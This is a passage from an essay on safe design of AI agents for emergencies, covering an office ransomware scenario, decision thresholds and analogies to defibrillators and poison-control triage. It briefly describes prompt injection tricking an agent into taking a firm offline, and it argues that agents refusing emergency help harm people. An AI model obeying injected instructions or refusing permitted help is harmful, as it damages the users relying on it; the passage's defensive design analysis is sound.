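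The father's agent has an easy first step, because a call to Poison Control can hardly hurt the child. Suppose instead that an accounting firm with eight employees has an agent that can disconnect computers and shut them down. At six on a Friday evening, when only a receptionist is in the office, hundreds of files on one computer become unreadable within minutes. The cause may be ransomware, malicious software that encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment for the key, or it may be a new backup program that somebody installed that afternoon.

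The receptionist can see whether a file opens and whether a ransom note is on the screen, but can't judge whether to take the firm offline. Every action that might contain the attack can also do damage.

| Action | If the attack is real | If it is a false alarm | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call a security specialist | Help starts sooner | One wasted call | The agent, at once |
| Disconnect the affected computer from the network | May stop the spread | One person cannot work | The agent, at once |
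| Disconnect the whole office | May save the server and backups | Nobody can work, and internet phones may fail | The agent, if the owner agreed beforehand |
| Switch off the server | May stop the encryption but can erase evidence in memory | May interrupt other work and damage files | The specialist |
| Restore old files or pay the ransom | May overwrite good data or waste the money | Pure loss | The owner, with the specialist |

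How likely an attack must be before the agent disconnects the office depends on the firm. If a false alarm would cost $5,000 and leaving the network up during a real attack would cost $95,000, the agent should disconnect the office when the probability of an attack exceeds 5%. At a veterinary clinic in the middle of an operation, a false alarm might be as bad as the attack, which would raise the threshold to 50%. These figures are invented, but no single threshold would suit both businesses.

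The owner can choose it beforehand with expert advice, much as a defibrillator's manufacturer sets the energy of the shock, so that a receptionist doesn't have to decide on a Friday evening. Many small firms will never discuss it with an expert, so by default the agent should have only the powers in the first two rows.

Cancelling is also harder than in the kitchen, because an attacker may control the owner's account. An order to stop should come through a separate channel, such as a call to a phone number registered in advance. The attacker might also want the shutdown, and could send a message that tricks the agent into taking the firm offline. OpenAI's Operator document describes prompt injection, in which malicious instructions on a website mislead an agent. This risk is another reason to prefer disconnection, which people can reverse in minutes, and to keep backups out of the agent's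 reach.

The safe end state would be that the spread has stopped and a specialist has taken charge, but the agent can guarantee neither. A small firm may have nobody to call on a Friday evening, so a developer should require a named specialist with out-of-hours cover before letting the agent disconnect the office. Even then, a false alarm could leave the firm worse off than if it had no agent, so the design passes the do-nothing test only for the smallest steps. The owner may still want the larger steps because the odds are good, but should know that they are a gamble.

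### Whether the comparison transfers to AI agents

The argument for using the older systems as a model has four premises:

1. People in an emergency often cannot monitor, judge or take over from the system that is helping them.
2. Some systems are safe for such people because the design does those jobs or passes them to a professional.
3. An untrained person who relies on an AI agent in a crisis is in the same position.
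4. The designers of an agent can do those jobs, or pass them on, by similar means.

If all four are true, an agent for crises should meet similar requirements.

There is good evidence that people cannot supervise automation in an emergency, since even trained pilots and drivers often struggle to do so. The evidence that good design can make up for this is strong for the defibrillator's rhythm analysis but much weaker for autoland, which has made only one complete emergency landing.

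An agent's user is mostly in the same position as a passenger or bystander. But the father can answer questions, which makes him more useful to the agent than a passenger is to autoland. The agent can also explain itself fluently, and he may trust a wrong explanation because it sounds good. In the chatbot trials, people had trouble telling good advice from bad, so being able to talk to the agent doesn't make him its supervisor.

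That leaves the claim that similar means will work, which is the weakest of the four.

A defibrillator and an autoland system each do one fixed task, whereas people can bring an agent any problem. Designers can partly address this by having the agent converse freely until it recognises a listed emergency, then follow a fixed, tested procedure. webPOISONCONTROL, which now has more than 3,000 sets of rules, shows that this is possible for many poisonings. But recognising the emergency is still an open-ended task, and experts don't work only by rules. *Tele-triaging*, a study of pharmacists at an Australian poisons centre, contrasts their flexible judgement with algorithm-driven systems. By webPOISONCONTROL's estimate, about 44% of the poisonings that US centres handle by phone could be handled online. The rest need a person, so the fixed procedure has to include a reliable way of reaching one.

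The older systems also read sensors, while an agent often has only a frightened person's account. Emergency dispatchers are useful despite the same problem. In *Accuracy of dispatch and prehospital triage performance in poisonings*, a study from northern Finland, dispatchers identified 526 of 658 poisonings (79.9%), but fewer than half of the cases they coded as poisonings were actually poisonings. An agent can rely less on the account by asking for a photo of the pill box or by making cautious assumptions. When a patient's weight is unknown, for example, webPOISONCONTROL assumes the lowest weight possible for their age.

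A defibrillator analyses the heart's rhythm, which tests the bystander's judgement that a shock is needed. An agent without sensors can't check the user's account of the emergency in this way, so it should take only actions that would do little harm if that account is wrong. It could call Poison Control, for example, but should not tell the user to give a drug.

Another objection is that a conversation has no safe end point comparable to an aircraft stopping on a runway. For the father, that end point is the handover to a specialist who has accepted the case. This answer fails when no specialist can be reached, as at the accounting firm that has none or in a remote place with no signal. Better software can't fix that, and developers shouldn't describe an agent as suitable for emergencies in which it has nobody to hand over to.

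A narrow emergency mode may handle unusual cases badly. Suppose it handles 98% of ordinary cases correctly but only 60% of unusual ones, while an agent with no fixed procedure handles 92% of both. The narrow mode does better overall if fewer than about 16% of cases are unusual. Well over 16% of poisonings are likely to fall outside any set of rules, so a narrow mode would do worse on poisonings unless it passed those cases to a specialist instead of forcing them into its categories.

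If a developer avoids these problems by having the agent refuse to help in emergencies, some people will come to harm because of the refusal. ACEP Now's *webpoisoncontrol is an automated online toxicology tool for patients* (2019) reported that almost 6,000 Americans a day called a poison centre, and estimated that another 4,000 to 9,000 had a poison exposure but didn't call. Some disliked phones or queues, some feared being judged, and some didn't want to scare a child who was listening. Most of those exposures were probably minor, but an agent that refused to help would also fail the people whose exposures were serious.

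Sending everyone to hospital is hardly better. *A Survey of Primary Care Offices* (Austin, Brooks and colleagues, 2012) asked 100 doctors' offices how they would handle typical poisoning calls if there were no poison centre. The offices would have referred 82.5% of the calls to 911 or an emergency department, whereas webPOISONCONTROL, which handled simpler cases, advised nearly three quarters of its users to stay at home. An agent that always recommends the emergency department may protect its developer from blame, but other patients will wait longer for care.
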